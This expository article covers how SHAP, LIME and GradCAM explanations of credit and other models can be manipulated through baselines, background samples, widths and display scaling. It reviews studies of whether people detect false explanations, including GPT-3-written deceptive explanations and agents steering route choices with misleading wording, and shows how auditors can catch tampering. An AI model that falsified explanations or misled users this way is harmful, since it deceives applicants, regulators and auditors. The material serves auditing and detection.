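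| Baseline | Baseline's output | Income | Debt | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three zeros | 50 | +20 | −10 | −30 | −20 |
| Postcode 1, the rest 0 | 20 | +20 | −10 | 0 | +10 |

Postcode now scores 0 because both applicants have the same postcode. The scores obey the sum rule for this baseline, since 30 − 20 is +10. The bank would get the same three scores by keeping the old baseline and changing postcode's −30 to 0 by hand. The sum check catches the hand edit but not the change of baseline, which is an indirect alteration.

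The total is positive despite the refusal because the model would refuse the new baseline applicant too. The scores explain why one refused applicant did better than another.

### SHAP: who is in the comparison group?

By choosing the background data, the bank can set the postcode score anywhere between −30 and 0. If 40% of the background applicants live in the marked-down district, the shortcut for linear models gives postcode a score of −30 × (1 − 0.4) = −18. If the bank instead uses customers of the applicant's own branch, of whom 80% live in the district, 50% have a good income and 20% have a debt, the scores become +10 for income, −8 for debt and −6 for postcode. Debt now appears to be the main reason against the applicant, and comparing people with other customers of their branch sounds reasonable.

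The Shapley formula does not determine which group a refused applicant should be compared with, so the lender has to choose. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that Regulation B, a US rule on credit decisions, and its official interpretations describe comparisons both with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants. In their simulated credit data, one refused applicant has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53% of the available revolving credit. When this applicant is compared with a random sample of applicants who only just passed, the delinquency contributes most to the shortfall in the score. Credit use contributes most when the comparison is with those who have more similar payment histories, who use 27% of their credit on average.

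Some researchers argue openly for a particular baseline. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares each candidate with a member of the advantaged group instead of the average candidate, because this shows whether the decision would differ if the candidate belonged to that group. It also argues that an average baseline could show bias in a decision that used no protected information. That doesn't hold for a formula like the bank's, where a coefficient of zero gives a score of zero against any baseline.

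Using different baselines for different groups is harder to defend. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives an example with integrated gradients, another attribution algorithm that measures features against a baseline. Two people earn 60 and 62, and the model gives income the same weight for both. If the baseline is 50 for the first person's group and 55 for the second's, their income scores are in the ratio 10 to 7, so the higher earner seems to benefit less from income. With a shared baseline, the higher earner gets the higher score, in line with the income difference of 2.

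Even a random choice of background data, made without intent to deceive, can reorder the features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions five times, using 100 background rows each time. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 credit records, the strongest feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller data sets, the strongest feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. The scores changed little, but a small change is enough to swap two features of nearly equal weight. Some of the variation probably came from KernelSHAP's random choice of feature subsets, which the researchers could not fully control.

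In the same team's tests, replacing the random rows with cluster centres that summarise the data made the runs agree much more closely. On the credit records, however, the scores were roughly three to eight times as far from those computed with the full training data as with random rows. A provider could therefore point to scores that hardly vary between runs but are consistently inaccurate.

There is also evidence of stability. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement-like material, found almost no difference between backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows. But it looked at importance over a whole data set, where fluctuations in individual scores tend to average out, and it varied only the number of rows. The branch example changes the kind of people the rows represent, which adding more rows would not undo.

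### SHAP: encoding, grouping and scale

A provider also chooses the form in which SHAP receives a feature. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Without changing the model, they sorted ages into 12 bands and replaced each person's age with the band's median. For one person, age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth. They also found that merging racial categories can bring race's score close to zero. Their largest shift, 20 places for age, came from models retrained on banded ages, so it reflects a change in the model as well as in the explanation.

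A simple model shows how banding shrinks a score. Suppose the model adds one point per year of age, the average age is 42 and the applicant is 30. Age scores −12. If the applicant's age is replaced with the band's median of 40, the score shrinks to −2. But SHAP is then explaining the output for a 40-year-old, which is 10 points higher than the applicant's. As long as the background average stays the same, an auditor who knows the applicant's real output will find that the sum of the scores is 10 points too high. Hwang and colleagues used a looser test and checked only whether the summed scores still led to the same decision.

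Splitting a feature can make it look weaker. If the bank's data recorded the district in three columns that each took off 10 points, the explanation would show three scores of −10, none larger than the one for debt. Adding them restores the −30 because the formula is linear. When features interact, the sum can differ from the score the combined feature would get. In a model that multiplies three features, each gets a score of ⅓ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. If SHAP treats two of them as one feature, it divides the output between two features instead of three, and the pair gets ½ instead of ⅔. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) makes the same point about categories that software splits into several yes-or-no columns.

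Grouping features can be appropriate. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a credit limit, the balance and the share of the limit in use as one feature, because changing only one of them would produce an applicant who cannot exist.

The scale of the output also affects the score. Many classifiers calculate *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), before converting them into a probability p. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 98% only to 99%. The same contribution therefore looks large or negligible depending on the scale and on the probability the applicant's other features already give. According to *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021), the most important feature of a logistic model can differ depending on whether the probability, the log-odds or the accept-or-reject decision is explained.

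The reference point also depends on whether the model's outputs are averaged as log-odds or as probabilities. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, two background applicants have log-odds of 0 and 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, equivalent to a probability of 88%, while averaging the probabilities gives 74%, equivalent to log-odds of 1.05.

### LIME: how wide is the neighbourhood?

LIME fits a line to the model's outputs near the input, and the provider decides how far "near" extends. Take a model with one feature, f(z) = z³, and fit a line without a penalty around z = 0, with points spread evenly between −*h* and *h*. The slope with the smallest squared error is the average of z·f(z) divided by the average of z²:

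$$\frac{\int_{-h}^{h} z\cdot z^3\,dz}{\int_{-h}^{h} z^2\,dz}=\frac{2h^5/5}{2h^3/3}=\frac{3h^2}{5}$$

The score is 0.006 at *h* = 0.1 and 2.4 at *h* = 2, and both fits are correct. The curve is flat at 0, so the small score describes the model's behaviour right at the input, while the large one describes the trend over the wider interval. A provider can therefore make the feature look irrelevant or decisive by choosing the interval's width.

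The width can even reverse a score's sign. For f(z) = z³ − z, the slope at width *h* is 3h²/5 − 1, which is −0.4 at *h* = 1 and +1.4 at *h* = 2. At a width of about 1.29 the slope is zero, even though the output depends only on this feature. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) reports such sign changes in LIME itself, and *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) warns that an unlucky width can give an important feature a coefficient of zero.

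*Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slightly different width can also change LIME's coefficients a lot for a model trained on German credit records. There is no agreed way to pick the right width. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes how a narrower neighbourhood lets the line fit the model better but makes the scores less stable from run to run. *s-LIME* (2022) notes that LIME for tables uses a default of 0.75 without further explanation. In one of the paper's examples, reducing it to 0.1 gave every feature a score of zero.

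The penalty probably contributes to those zeros. In the loan example, a variation that differs from the applicant in one feature is at distance 1, so with σ = 0.1 its weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰. With weights that small, even a badly fitting line adds almost nothing to the weighted error, so setting all the scores to zero reduces the penalty with almost no increase in error.

A stronger penalty has a similar effect at any width. In the loan example, the penalty moved every score a quarter of a point towards zero. A penalty forty times as strong moves each score ten points, so LIME reports +10, 0 and −20, and debt disappears from the explanation. The bank couldn't hide postcode this way, because any penalty strong enough to remove the −30 would remove the other two scores first.

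LIME's scores also depend on which variations it is allowed to generate. Many variations are impossible in reality, such as internet traffic with settings that its protocol does not have. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared standard LIME with a version that samples differently and repairs impossible variations. In six of the twelve settings tested, standard LIME picked the same top features in every run, a perfect repeatability of 1, while the repaired version averaged 0.575. In five of the twelve, a measure of how well the scores matched the model's behaviour changed sign. The perfect repeatability was specific to one way of sampling and did not show that the scores were right.

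Changing the random seed changes the sample, even if every other setting stays the same. For example, a line fitted to z³ at the points −1, 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, while a line fitted at −2, 0 and 2 has a slope of 4. Both samples could come from the interval from −2 to 2, where a line fitted to the whole curve has a slope of 2.4. LIME uses thousands of points, so its sampling error is normally much smaller, but a provider who can rerun it with different seeds can still choose among several unedited results.

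### GradCAM: which class, which layer, which colours?

GradCAM explains one class at a time. The small network with the maps (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) had weights of 2 and −1 and gave (2, 0, 3). If a competing class has the opposite weights, −2 and 1, the weighted sum is (−2, 3, −3) and GradCAM gives (0, 3, 0). The second position, which was dark, is now the only bright one. A map therefore can't be interpreted without the name of its class, and a provider can change the map completely by explaining a class that the model did not choose.

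GradCAM can use a convolutional layer other than the last. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers locate objects progressively worse, which is a good reason to use the last one. But the best layer can depend on how quality is measured. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a range of attribution methods for images. One measure gave its best results at layer 14 for almost all of them, and another gave its best results in later layers.

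Programs called GradCAM can also calculate scores differently. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found implementations that use only the positive gradients. In the small network, this removes the second channel and turns (2, 0, 3) into (2, 0, 4). Selvaraju and colleagues measured how often variants of their method failed to locate the object in a photograph. The standard version failed in 59.65% of cases, a version without the ReLU in 74.98%, and one with absolute gradients in 58.19%. A provider could defend using absolute gradients as a small improvement, even though this treats evidence against a class as evidence for it.

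The scaling used to display a map is another setting that changes its scores. *CAManim* (2023) scales a map either by the range of values in its own layer or by the range across all layers. If the highest value in any layer is 30, the map (2, 0, 3) displays as (0.67, 0, 1) with the first method and as a much fainter (0.07, 0, 0.1) with the second, where values are approximate. A reader could take the fainter map to mean that the model detected nothing important.

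### The disagreement problem

Researchers call conflicts between explanations of the same prediction the *disagreement problem*. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners said they encountered it in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey cite a median rank correlation below 0.5 between different methods' explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features in the same order.

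Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with a rejected applicant from an Australian credit data set. They ran ten algorithms for *counterfactual explanations*, which name changes to the input that would have reversed the decision. One algorithm found no such change, and the others gave widely differing answers. Any of the applicant's features could appear in the explanation, depending on which algorithm was used. According to research that Goethals and colleagues cite, most developers settle such conflicts by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference.

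A provider can exploit this by switching to another algorithm, changing the settings or implementation of the one it uses, or rerunning a random algorithm until it likes the result. Goethals and colleagues think that switching algorithms between customers would attract the most attention, because the explanations might have a different format. Changing the width or baseline doesn't affect the format. In all three cases the explanation remains technically correct, so the provider can defend it.

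### A reproducible score need not be truthful

Laberge and colleagues found that a selectively chosen background sample could cut a sensitive feature's score by up to 90% in explanations of why two groups had different outcomes. An auditor who runs SHAP on the supplied sample gets the same low score as the provider, which confirms the calculation but not that the provider drew the sample as it said it did. If the provider promised a random sample of its customers, the score is false even though anyone can reproduce it. Conversely, a truthful LIME score may be impossible to reproduce because nobody recorded the seed.

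Whether the bank's scores of +20, −10 and 0 are truthful depends on the settings it states. If the bank states that it used a baseline from the marked-down district, the scores are truthful and have an explanation fidelity of 1. If it claims to have used a baseline of three zeros, the same scores have a fidelity of 0.20.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for counterfactuals. It defines cherry-picking as reporting an explanation that is not the best one by the provider's own ranking rule. In its example, a lender's rule favours explanations that change few features. The lender tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, when being a man would have been enough. The lender could also look at the candidate explanations first and then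 announce a ranking rule that favours the one it wants to report. An auditor who applies that rule will get the same explanation and find nothing wrong.

### When is a choice of settings a manipulation?

A provider accused of manipulation can reply that it had to choose some setting. Sarpong and Commey agree that no attribution method is free of assumptions. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) goes further and argues that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues see little harm in this when everyone has the same goal, as when engineers debug their own model. They consider such explanations pointless or even harmful between a bank and an applicant it has refused, because the bank will choose in its own interest.

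The existence of a choice proves nothing against the provider, as the reply says, but it doesn't justify every choice. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable settings, such as those whose results do not depend on the model. The bank's new baseline has this defect when a regulator wants to know whether the district counts against applicants. Comparing two people from that district gives postcode a score of 0 whether the model deducts 30 points or 300. The same baseline is right for an applicant who wants to know how they compare with their neighbours. The bank misleads the regulator by presenting this comparison between neighbours as proof that postcode plays no role.

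How the provider chose the setting also matters. A bank that picked a baseline because it suited the question would keep it even if the result was embarrassing, whereas a bank that tried five baselines and kept the one that gave a score of zero was choosing the result. The score looks the same in both cases, which is the argument for making providers fix their settings in advance. Using different settings for different applicants without giving a reason is more suspicious, because it is hard to see what question would require it.

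As a short-term measure, Goethals and colleagues want regulators to demand full disclosure of the method and its settings, although they concede that this would leave some room for manipulation. Disclosure helps more with some settings than with others. A careful reader who sees "compared with an applicant from your own district" can work out why postcode scored 0, but cannot tell from "compared with 100 customers" how the bank picked them.

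A bank could also report the scores for more than one reasonable baseline. If an applicant sees a postcode score of −30 when compared with someone from another district and 0 when compared with a neighbour, they can tell that the model deducts 30 points for their address.

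## Do people notice that an explanation is false?

The loan applicant who receives the scores +20, −40 and 0 from the bank has little to compare them with. The scores pass the sum check, and computing the true scores requires the bank's model or a good copy of it.

The applicant could test the explanation by paying off the debt and applying again. The bank's formula would then give 40 points, whereas a debt score of −40 would lead the applicant to expect 70. This test might take months, and the bank may have changed the model by then. It also fails when features interact. In the model that multiplies two features, each has a correct score of ½ at (1, 1), yet switching either one off lowers the output by 1. Someone who ran the test on this model would wrongly conclude that an honest provider had halved the scores.

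The applicant can then only judge plausibility, meaning whether the scores fit what they would expect. This is a weak test because models can use features in unexpected ways and a provider can choose false scores that sound reasonable. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that users receive explanations whose correctness they "cannot verify".

### False decisions with truthful scores

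Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant saw 25 film reviews classified as positive or negative, with GradCAM highlights on the words that supported the classification. For each review, they answered "Is the classification correct?" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers excluded people who spent less than five seconds per question or always gave the same answer, which left 140 participants and 3,500 answers. Mean agreement was 3.74 for truthful items and 3.58 for deceptive ones (p = 0.008).

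The paper defines FT, its code for the deceptive items, in two conflicting ways. Its table of scenarios defines FT as an unaltered prediction with an incorrect explanation, but its description of the experiments uses FT for an altered prediction with the highlights that GradCAM gives for that prediction. The sample items fit the second definition. The same review appears once as positive and once as negative, and the researchers say that the highlights match the displayed classification in both scenarios. Participants therefore almost certainly saw altered predictions with genuine GradCAM scores.

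The midpoint of the scale is 3, so on average people agreed even with classifications that the researchers had reversed. Some of the reversed classifications were correct, because the model was right about only 87% of reviews. If the researchers drew reviews without regard to the model's mistakes, the gap in agreement between correct and incorrect classifications would be about 0.22 points instead of 0.16, which is still small. Careless reading may explain part of this, since the sample review has more than a hundred words, too many to read in five seconds.

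Schneider and colleagues conclude that the majority may often be fooled but that people can detect deception collectively. The averages support this, but an applicant who receives a single explanation can't average thousands of answers. The participants also had an advantage over loan applicants, because anyone who reads a film review can judge whether it is positive.

The study does not establish whether people notice a false score. Participants apparently never saw zeroed or noisy scores next to a true classification, and the researchers asked them about the classification, not the highlights. The study also had no group without highlights, so the results cannot show whether the highlights made the false classifications more convincing.

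A master's thesis from Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), includes that comparison for SHAP. Seventy participants judged 25 short news items as true or fake, before and after seeing a model's verdict. Yao chose the items so that the model was wrong about ten of them. The SHAP scores for the words were genuine, and only their display varied. When the model was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 85 of 140 cases if they saw only the verdict and its probability, and in 86 of 140 if they also saw the words highlighted by SHAP score.

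Truthful scores thus did not visibly help people recognise a wrong verdict, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. People's confidence rose more with truthful scores, by 8.1 points on a 100-point scale compared with 5.1 for the verdict alone. People agreed somewhat less with wrong verdicts when the highlights were revealed a few at a time or when they were warned that the model can fail, but these differences were also inconclusive.

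### False advice with written explanations

Written arguments seem more persuasive than highlights. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate the truth of news headlines from 1 to 5, and analysed 11,780 ratings. After each first rating, participants saw an AI system's judgement and could revise their own. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason that the language model GPT-3 had written. The researchers manipulated the labels and the text, and the study included no feature scores.

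A false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation made the increase 0.32 points larger and the decrease 0.72 points larger. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected.

Explanations that did not logically support their label were less convincing. Readers can judge whether a written conclusion follows from its reasons, even without knowing whether those reasons are true. They can't do this with a debt score of −40, because it contains no argument.

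People can also be slow to check a recommendation against information they already have. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, showed 50 participants maps with several routes and the travel time of each. Participants chose a route, received a recommendation from an AI agent, and chose again. The agents promoted routes that were typically longer, and the researchers manipulated the recommendation and its wording, again without any feature scores. One agent made many true but irrelevant remarks about topography and traffic signals. Another compared its route only with worse ones. Each of these two agents changed participants' choices more than 43% of the time.

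Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once. An agent that talked about formulas succeeded only 15% of the time, and one that flattered the participant 18%, so simply giving an explanation was not enough. A comparison agent that gave a false recommendation without an explicit explanation succeeded 10.7% of the time. It also listed the routes in a table by speed, which made the better choice easier to see, so the missing explanation may account for only part of its lower success rate.

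*When AI Persuades* (2026) reports a similar result for trust. When people based their trust on the explanation, they trusted persuasive explanations of wrong AI outputs almost as much as ordinary ones.

### False scores with an unchanged prediction

In the experiments closest to the bank's deception, researchers falsify the scores but leave the prediction unchanged. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, surveyed 197 data scientists about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Participants saw charts from either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can be plotted directly. For 97 participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

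Participants who saw rearranged charts were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as those who saw genuine ones. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, particularly if they had seen the additive model's charts. Apparently they had noticed something odd and blamed the model for it. Few expressed suspicion in writing, and most still considered the model ready for use. One participant with rearranged SHAP charts went through the person's education, job, marriage and race and found that the result "makes actual sense".

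Few of these participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, although they had machine-learning experience and a tutorial at hand. In a smaller study by the same team, one of 11 data scientists complained that the SHAP values had "no context for what they are". Someone who doesn't know what a score of −30 measures is unlikely to notice that it should have been −10.

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether false scores change what people decide. They trained a small neural network on the decisions of 272 people to predict how someone would respond to a given set of scores. They then used it to compute false scores meant to make people treat two groups differently, for example by judging men to be high earners and women to be low earners. They left the AI's predictions unchanged and designed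 the false scores so that their total still supported the prediction.

In the main comparison, 913 participants each judged 15 cases in one of four tasks and saw SHAP, LIME or manipulated scores. Among those who saw manipulated scores, errors were significantly more unequal between the groups when they judged incomes, the risk of reoffending and bias in texts. For toxic language, the effect was only marginally significant.

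Li and Yin say that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. They infer this from ratings of the explanations' usefulness, transparency and similar qualities, which mostly did not differ between manipulated and genuine scores. This evidence is indirect, because a participant could find the scores suspicious and still rate them as useful. The exception was the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI less with manipulated scores than with LIME scores. People also did best on this task, which suggests that knowing the subject helps them notice manipulation, although one exception among many comparisons may be due to chance.

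Someone used to LIME would not have detected the manipulation by adding up the scores. In the reoffending task, the sum of the manipulated scores correlated with the AI's prediction at 0.38, close to the 0.40 for LIME, whereas the correlation for SHAP was 0.97. The researchers also computed false scores intended to improve people's decisions. These scores raised accuracy in three of the four tasks, and their ratings did not differ from those of genuine scores in any task.

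Even asking people directly about errors may not help much. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) asked 21 people, mostly computer science students, whether they could find anything wrong with a model of Californian house prices or its data. Weber had swapped the labels of longitude, one of the most important features, and the number of households, one of the least important, the same mistake as the engineer's mixed-up columns. In the resulting explanations, latitude mattered a great deal and longitude hardly at all. Weber had also falsified some of the income data. Only two participants found one of the faults with SHAP, and only one did with LIME. The exact rate is uncertain with so few participants, but the inconsistency between latitude and longitude was easier to spot than a wrong number for debt would be.

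### Changing only the size of a score

Each experiment altered something different, and the questions to participants differed as well:

| Experiment | What the researchers altered | What they asked participants to do |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | The decision, with scores that matched it | Say whether the classification was correct |
| Yao | Only the display of genuine scores | Judge whether a news item was true |
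| Danry and colleagues | The label and the text | Rate the truth of a headline |
| Masters and colleagues | The recommendation and the text | Choose a route |
| Kaur and colleagues | Which score belonged to which feature | Assess the explanation and the model |
| Li and Yin | The scores, including their signs and order | Make a decision, then rate the explanations |
| Weber | Two feature labels and some of the data | Look for faults |

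No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only the size of feature scores while keeping the prediction, the reasons and the signs the same. An example of such a change is a bank reporting −15 for a debt that lowered the score by 10 points.

Baer and colleagues came closest to a graded test, though they varied the position of highlights, not the size of scores. Their 200 participants saw curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, with a highlight on the part that supposedly decided the class. The highlight overlapped the decisive part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answer for 20 more. This resembles decision fidelity, with a person in place of the classifier.

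Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlights. Participants had also practised with feedback, which an applicant with one letter from the bank does not get.

Given these results, most people would probably miss a score that is wrong only in size. A direct test would show one group −10 for debt and another −15, with the same decision and the same other scores, and ask both whether the scores look false. The test needs the group that sees the true score, because without it a participant who distrusts every explanation would appear to detect every falsehood. If 30% of each group called the scores false, there would be no evidence that anyone had noticed the change. Researchers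 would also need to test changes that reorder the features separately from changes that keep their order, because a reader who looks only at which bar is longest would miss a change that keeps the order.

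## How does an auditor who can run the model check a score?

An auditor with access to the bank's model can compute the truthful scores and compare them with the reported ones. Comparing the scores is easy, but the auditor first has to reproduce the provider's calculation exactly and then allow for chance differences. This makes the check harder than Schneider and colleagues suggest when they call it easy.

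### Recomputing the score

The auditor starts with the version of the model that made the decision, because a later version may give different scores. That version must reproduce the recorded output, which is 30 for the applicant with a good income, a debt and a bad postcode.

Reproducing one applicant's score does not prove that the auditor has the model the bank used. The formula 50 + 20·income − 40·debt also gives this applicant 30, and with a baseline of three zeros its truthful SHAP scores are +20, −40 and 0, the same as the bank's false explanation. The two formulas give different scores to everyone who has only the debt or only the bad postcode, so checking a few dozen past decisions would reveal the substitute. For this check, the auditor needs records that the bank could not rewrite later, such as letters to customers or a cryptographic commitment to the model.

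Next, the auditor fixes the algorithm, its settings and its data:

| Algorithm | Access it needs | What the auditor has to fix | How far two honest runs can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | The model's outputs | Background rows, definition of a missing feature, encoding, output scale | Not at all if exact and with the same rows; otherwise by sampling error |
| LIME | The model's outputs | Width, penalty, limit on features, way of sampling, number of variations, seed | Not at all with the same seed and software; otherwise by sampling error |
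| GradCAM | The network's activations and gradients | Class, layer, variant of the method, display scale | Only by rounding |

An auditor who can only send inputs and receive predictions can recompute SHAP and LIME scores but not a GradCAM map. For the loan model, exact SHAP takes at most eight runs per background applicant, or 800 runs for 100 background applicants.

### How large a difference is suspicious?

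Suppose the bank says that it compared the applicant with its average customer. The auditor draws 100 customers at random from the bank's files, and 20 of them live in the marked-down district. Compared with each of those 20, the applicant's postcode contributes 0, and compared with each of the other 80 it contributes −30. The average is −24. Another random draw would contain a few more or fewer people from the district, and the standard error measures how much the score typically moves as a result:

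$$\text{standard error} = \frac{30\sqrt{0.2\times 0.8}}{\sqrt{100}} = 1.2$$

Laberge and colleagues show that the errors of such averages are approximately normal in large samples, so about 95% of them lie within two standard errors. A reported postcode score of 0 is 20 standard errors from −24, which rules out chance. A reported −23 is less than one standard error away, so the auditor can't tell it from an unaltered score.

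With 10,000 customers, the auditor's standard error falls to 0.12, and a reported score of −23 becomes suspicious too. This holds only if the bank averaged over all its customers. If the bank used its own random sample of 100, its score also has a standard error of 1.2, which the auditor can't reduce by computing more. The difference between the scores from two independent samples of 100 has a standard error of about 1.7. A reported score of 0 is still 14 standard errors from the auditor's score, and the bank could have obtained it honestly only if all 100 of its randomly chosen customers had come from the district.

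The auditor can remove this uncertainty by asking for the rows the bank used, or for the seed that selected them. The recomputed score should then match except for rounding, and even a one-point difference needs an explanation. If the bank drew a fresh sample for every applicant, the auditor can also average the scores from many explanations. Over 100 similar applicants, the bank's sampling error shrinks to 0.12 points, so if the bank made every postcode score one point too mild, the average would be off by about eight standard errors. Averaging does not help if the bank used one sample for everybody, because that sample shifts all the scores in the same direction.

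For LIME, the auditor can run the algorithm with many random seeds and see how far the scores spread. For the curve z³ from earlier, with variations spread evenly between −2 and 2, the best line has a slope of 2.4. With 5,000 variations, the slope has a standard error of about 0.02, and two unaltered runs rarely differ by more than 0.05. Given those settings, a reported score of 2.0 would be false.

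An auditor who checks many scores also needs a stricter threshold. If a difference of two standard errors counts as suspicious, an unaltered explanation with 50 features will produce about two false alarms. At four standard errors, about one in 16,000 unaltered scores will produce a false alarm.

### Changing one feature

A simpler test is to change one feature and see what happens to the output. This might take the applicant months, but the auditor only has to run the model again. Changing our applicant's postcode raises the output from 30 to 60 and turns the refusal into an approval, so a bank that reported a postcode score of 0 would have to explain the discrepancy.

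Schneider and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose a provider zeroes the scores of both values of postcode. The omission is detectable if two inputs differ only in postcode and the model decides differently about them. Since everything else is the same, the postcode must have caused the change, which is inconsistent with a score of 0 for both inputs. Schneider and colleagues note that a data set may not contain such a pair, and that checking every possible input usually takes too long. An auditor who can run the model can at least create pairs that differ only in postcode.

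The theorem assumes that the output does not depend on a feature whose score is zero, but this does not hold for SHAP in the example from Létoffé and colleagues. In that example, the true score of x₁ is 0 at both (1, 1) and (0, 1), yet the outputs are 1 and 2. If the decision threshold lies between these outputs, the pair of points meets the theorem's condition even though nobody set a score to zero. The one-feature test can therefore wrongly flag an honest provider, so the auditor should recompute the score before drawing a conclusion.

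The test can also miss a false score. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has been bankrupt or has missed three payments:

| Bankrupt (A) | Missed payments (B) | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an applicant has both problems, changing either one alone leaves the refusal in place. SHAP still gives each feature a score of 0.5, because whichever one it switches on first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each comes first in half of the orderings. The bank could instead report 0 for the bankruptcy and 1 for the missed payments. Those scores would pass the sum check, and the one-feature test on this applicant would not reveal the error.

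If the bank sets the score for bankruptcy to zero for every applicant, the auditor can still catch it by comparing the first two rows of the table. If the bank does this only for applicants with both problems, the auditor can't detect it by comparing inputs that differ in one feature, and would have to change both features together. With 20 features there are 190 pairs of features to test, and testing larger combinations as well would mean repeating the SHAP calculation.

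The size of a change can't replace the score either, as the example of the model that multiplies two features shows, so the test is best for quickly finding a suspicious score of zero.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to judging explanations by changing inputs. LIME and SHAP also feed the model altered inputs, so such a test shares their assumptions and may favour some algorithms over others. This objection is serious when the aim is to find which algorithm describes a model best. It matters less when checking a reported score, because a truthful score is by definition the one the stated algorithm gives, even if that algorithm uses altered inputs.

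Their alternative asks how well the features with the largest scores predict the model's output on real data. This test detects the false scores for the loan applicant. The truthful scores put postcode and income at the top, and the bank refuses everyone with a good income and a bad postcode, so these two features correctly predict the refusal. The false scores +20, −40 and 0 put debt and income at the top. If 80% of customers with a debt and a good income have a good postcode, most of them get the loan, so these two features wrongly predict approval. But the test depends only on which features rank highest, so it can't detect changes in the size of the scores that preserve their order. It also misses the false zero for bankruptcy, because the missed payments alone predict that refusal.

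### When the provider supplies the background data

An auditor who recomputes a SHAP score on rows that the bank selected may only repeat a biased calculation. Laberge and colleagues describe how an auditor could test the selection. The bank first gives the auditor the model's outputs for its whole data set, separately for two groups, but keeps the other features private. Later it supplies a small sample with all features. The auditor runs the model on this sample and compares the outputs with those for the whole data set.

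The auditor compares two sets of outputs with two statistical tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the share of outputs below each possible value in both sets and finds the largest difference between those shares. The Wald test compares the sets' averages. The auditor runs both tests on each of two groups, and each of the four tests uses a quarter of the 5% significance level to keep the overall rate of false alarms below about 5%. On samples that the researchers had drawn honestly, the tests raised a false alarm in 3.8% to 5.0% of cases.

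An alarm is therefore good evidence of a biased sample, but silence is poor evidence of an honest one. The samples that cut a sensitive feature's score by up to 90% consistently passed. The loan formula shows why this is possible. An applicant with only a debt scores 40, and so does one with a good income and a bad postcode:

| Kind of background applicant | Output | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
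| Good income and bad postcode | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Debt only | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Three zeros | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Postcode score of the refused applicant** | | **−24** | **−15** |

The two samples have identical outputs, so every test that uses only outputs gives the same result for both. The SHAP scores also have the same sum in both, −15, because the average output is 45 in each.

The auditor has to look at the features themselves. If 20% of the bank's customers live in the district, a random sample of 100 should contain about 20 of them, with a standard error of 4. Fifty is 7.5 standard errors too many. The 20% figure has to come from a source that the bank can't alter for the audit, such as its complete customer file or earlier returns to its regulator.

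Checking features one at a time is not enough when they interact. For the model that multiplies two features, each feature of the input (1, 1) scores ¼ when half of the background rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). If half are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0) instead, each feature is still 1 in half of the rows, but the scores double to ½. The auditor should therefore also compare combinations of features. The output test would have helped here too, because the model's outputs differ between the two backgrounds.

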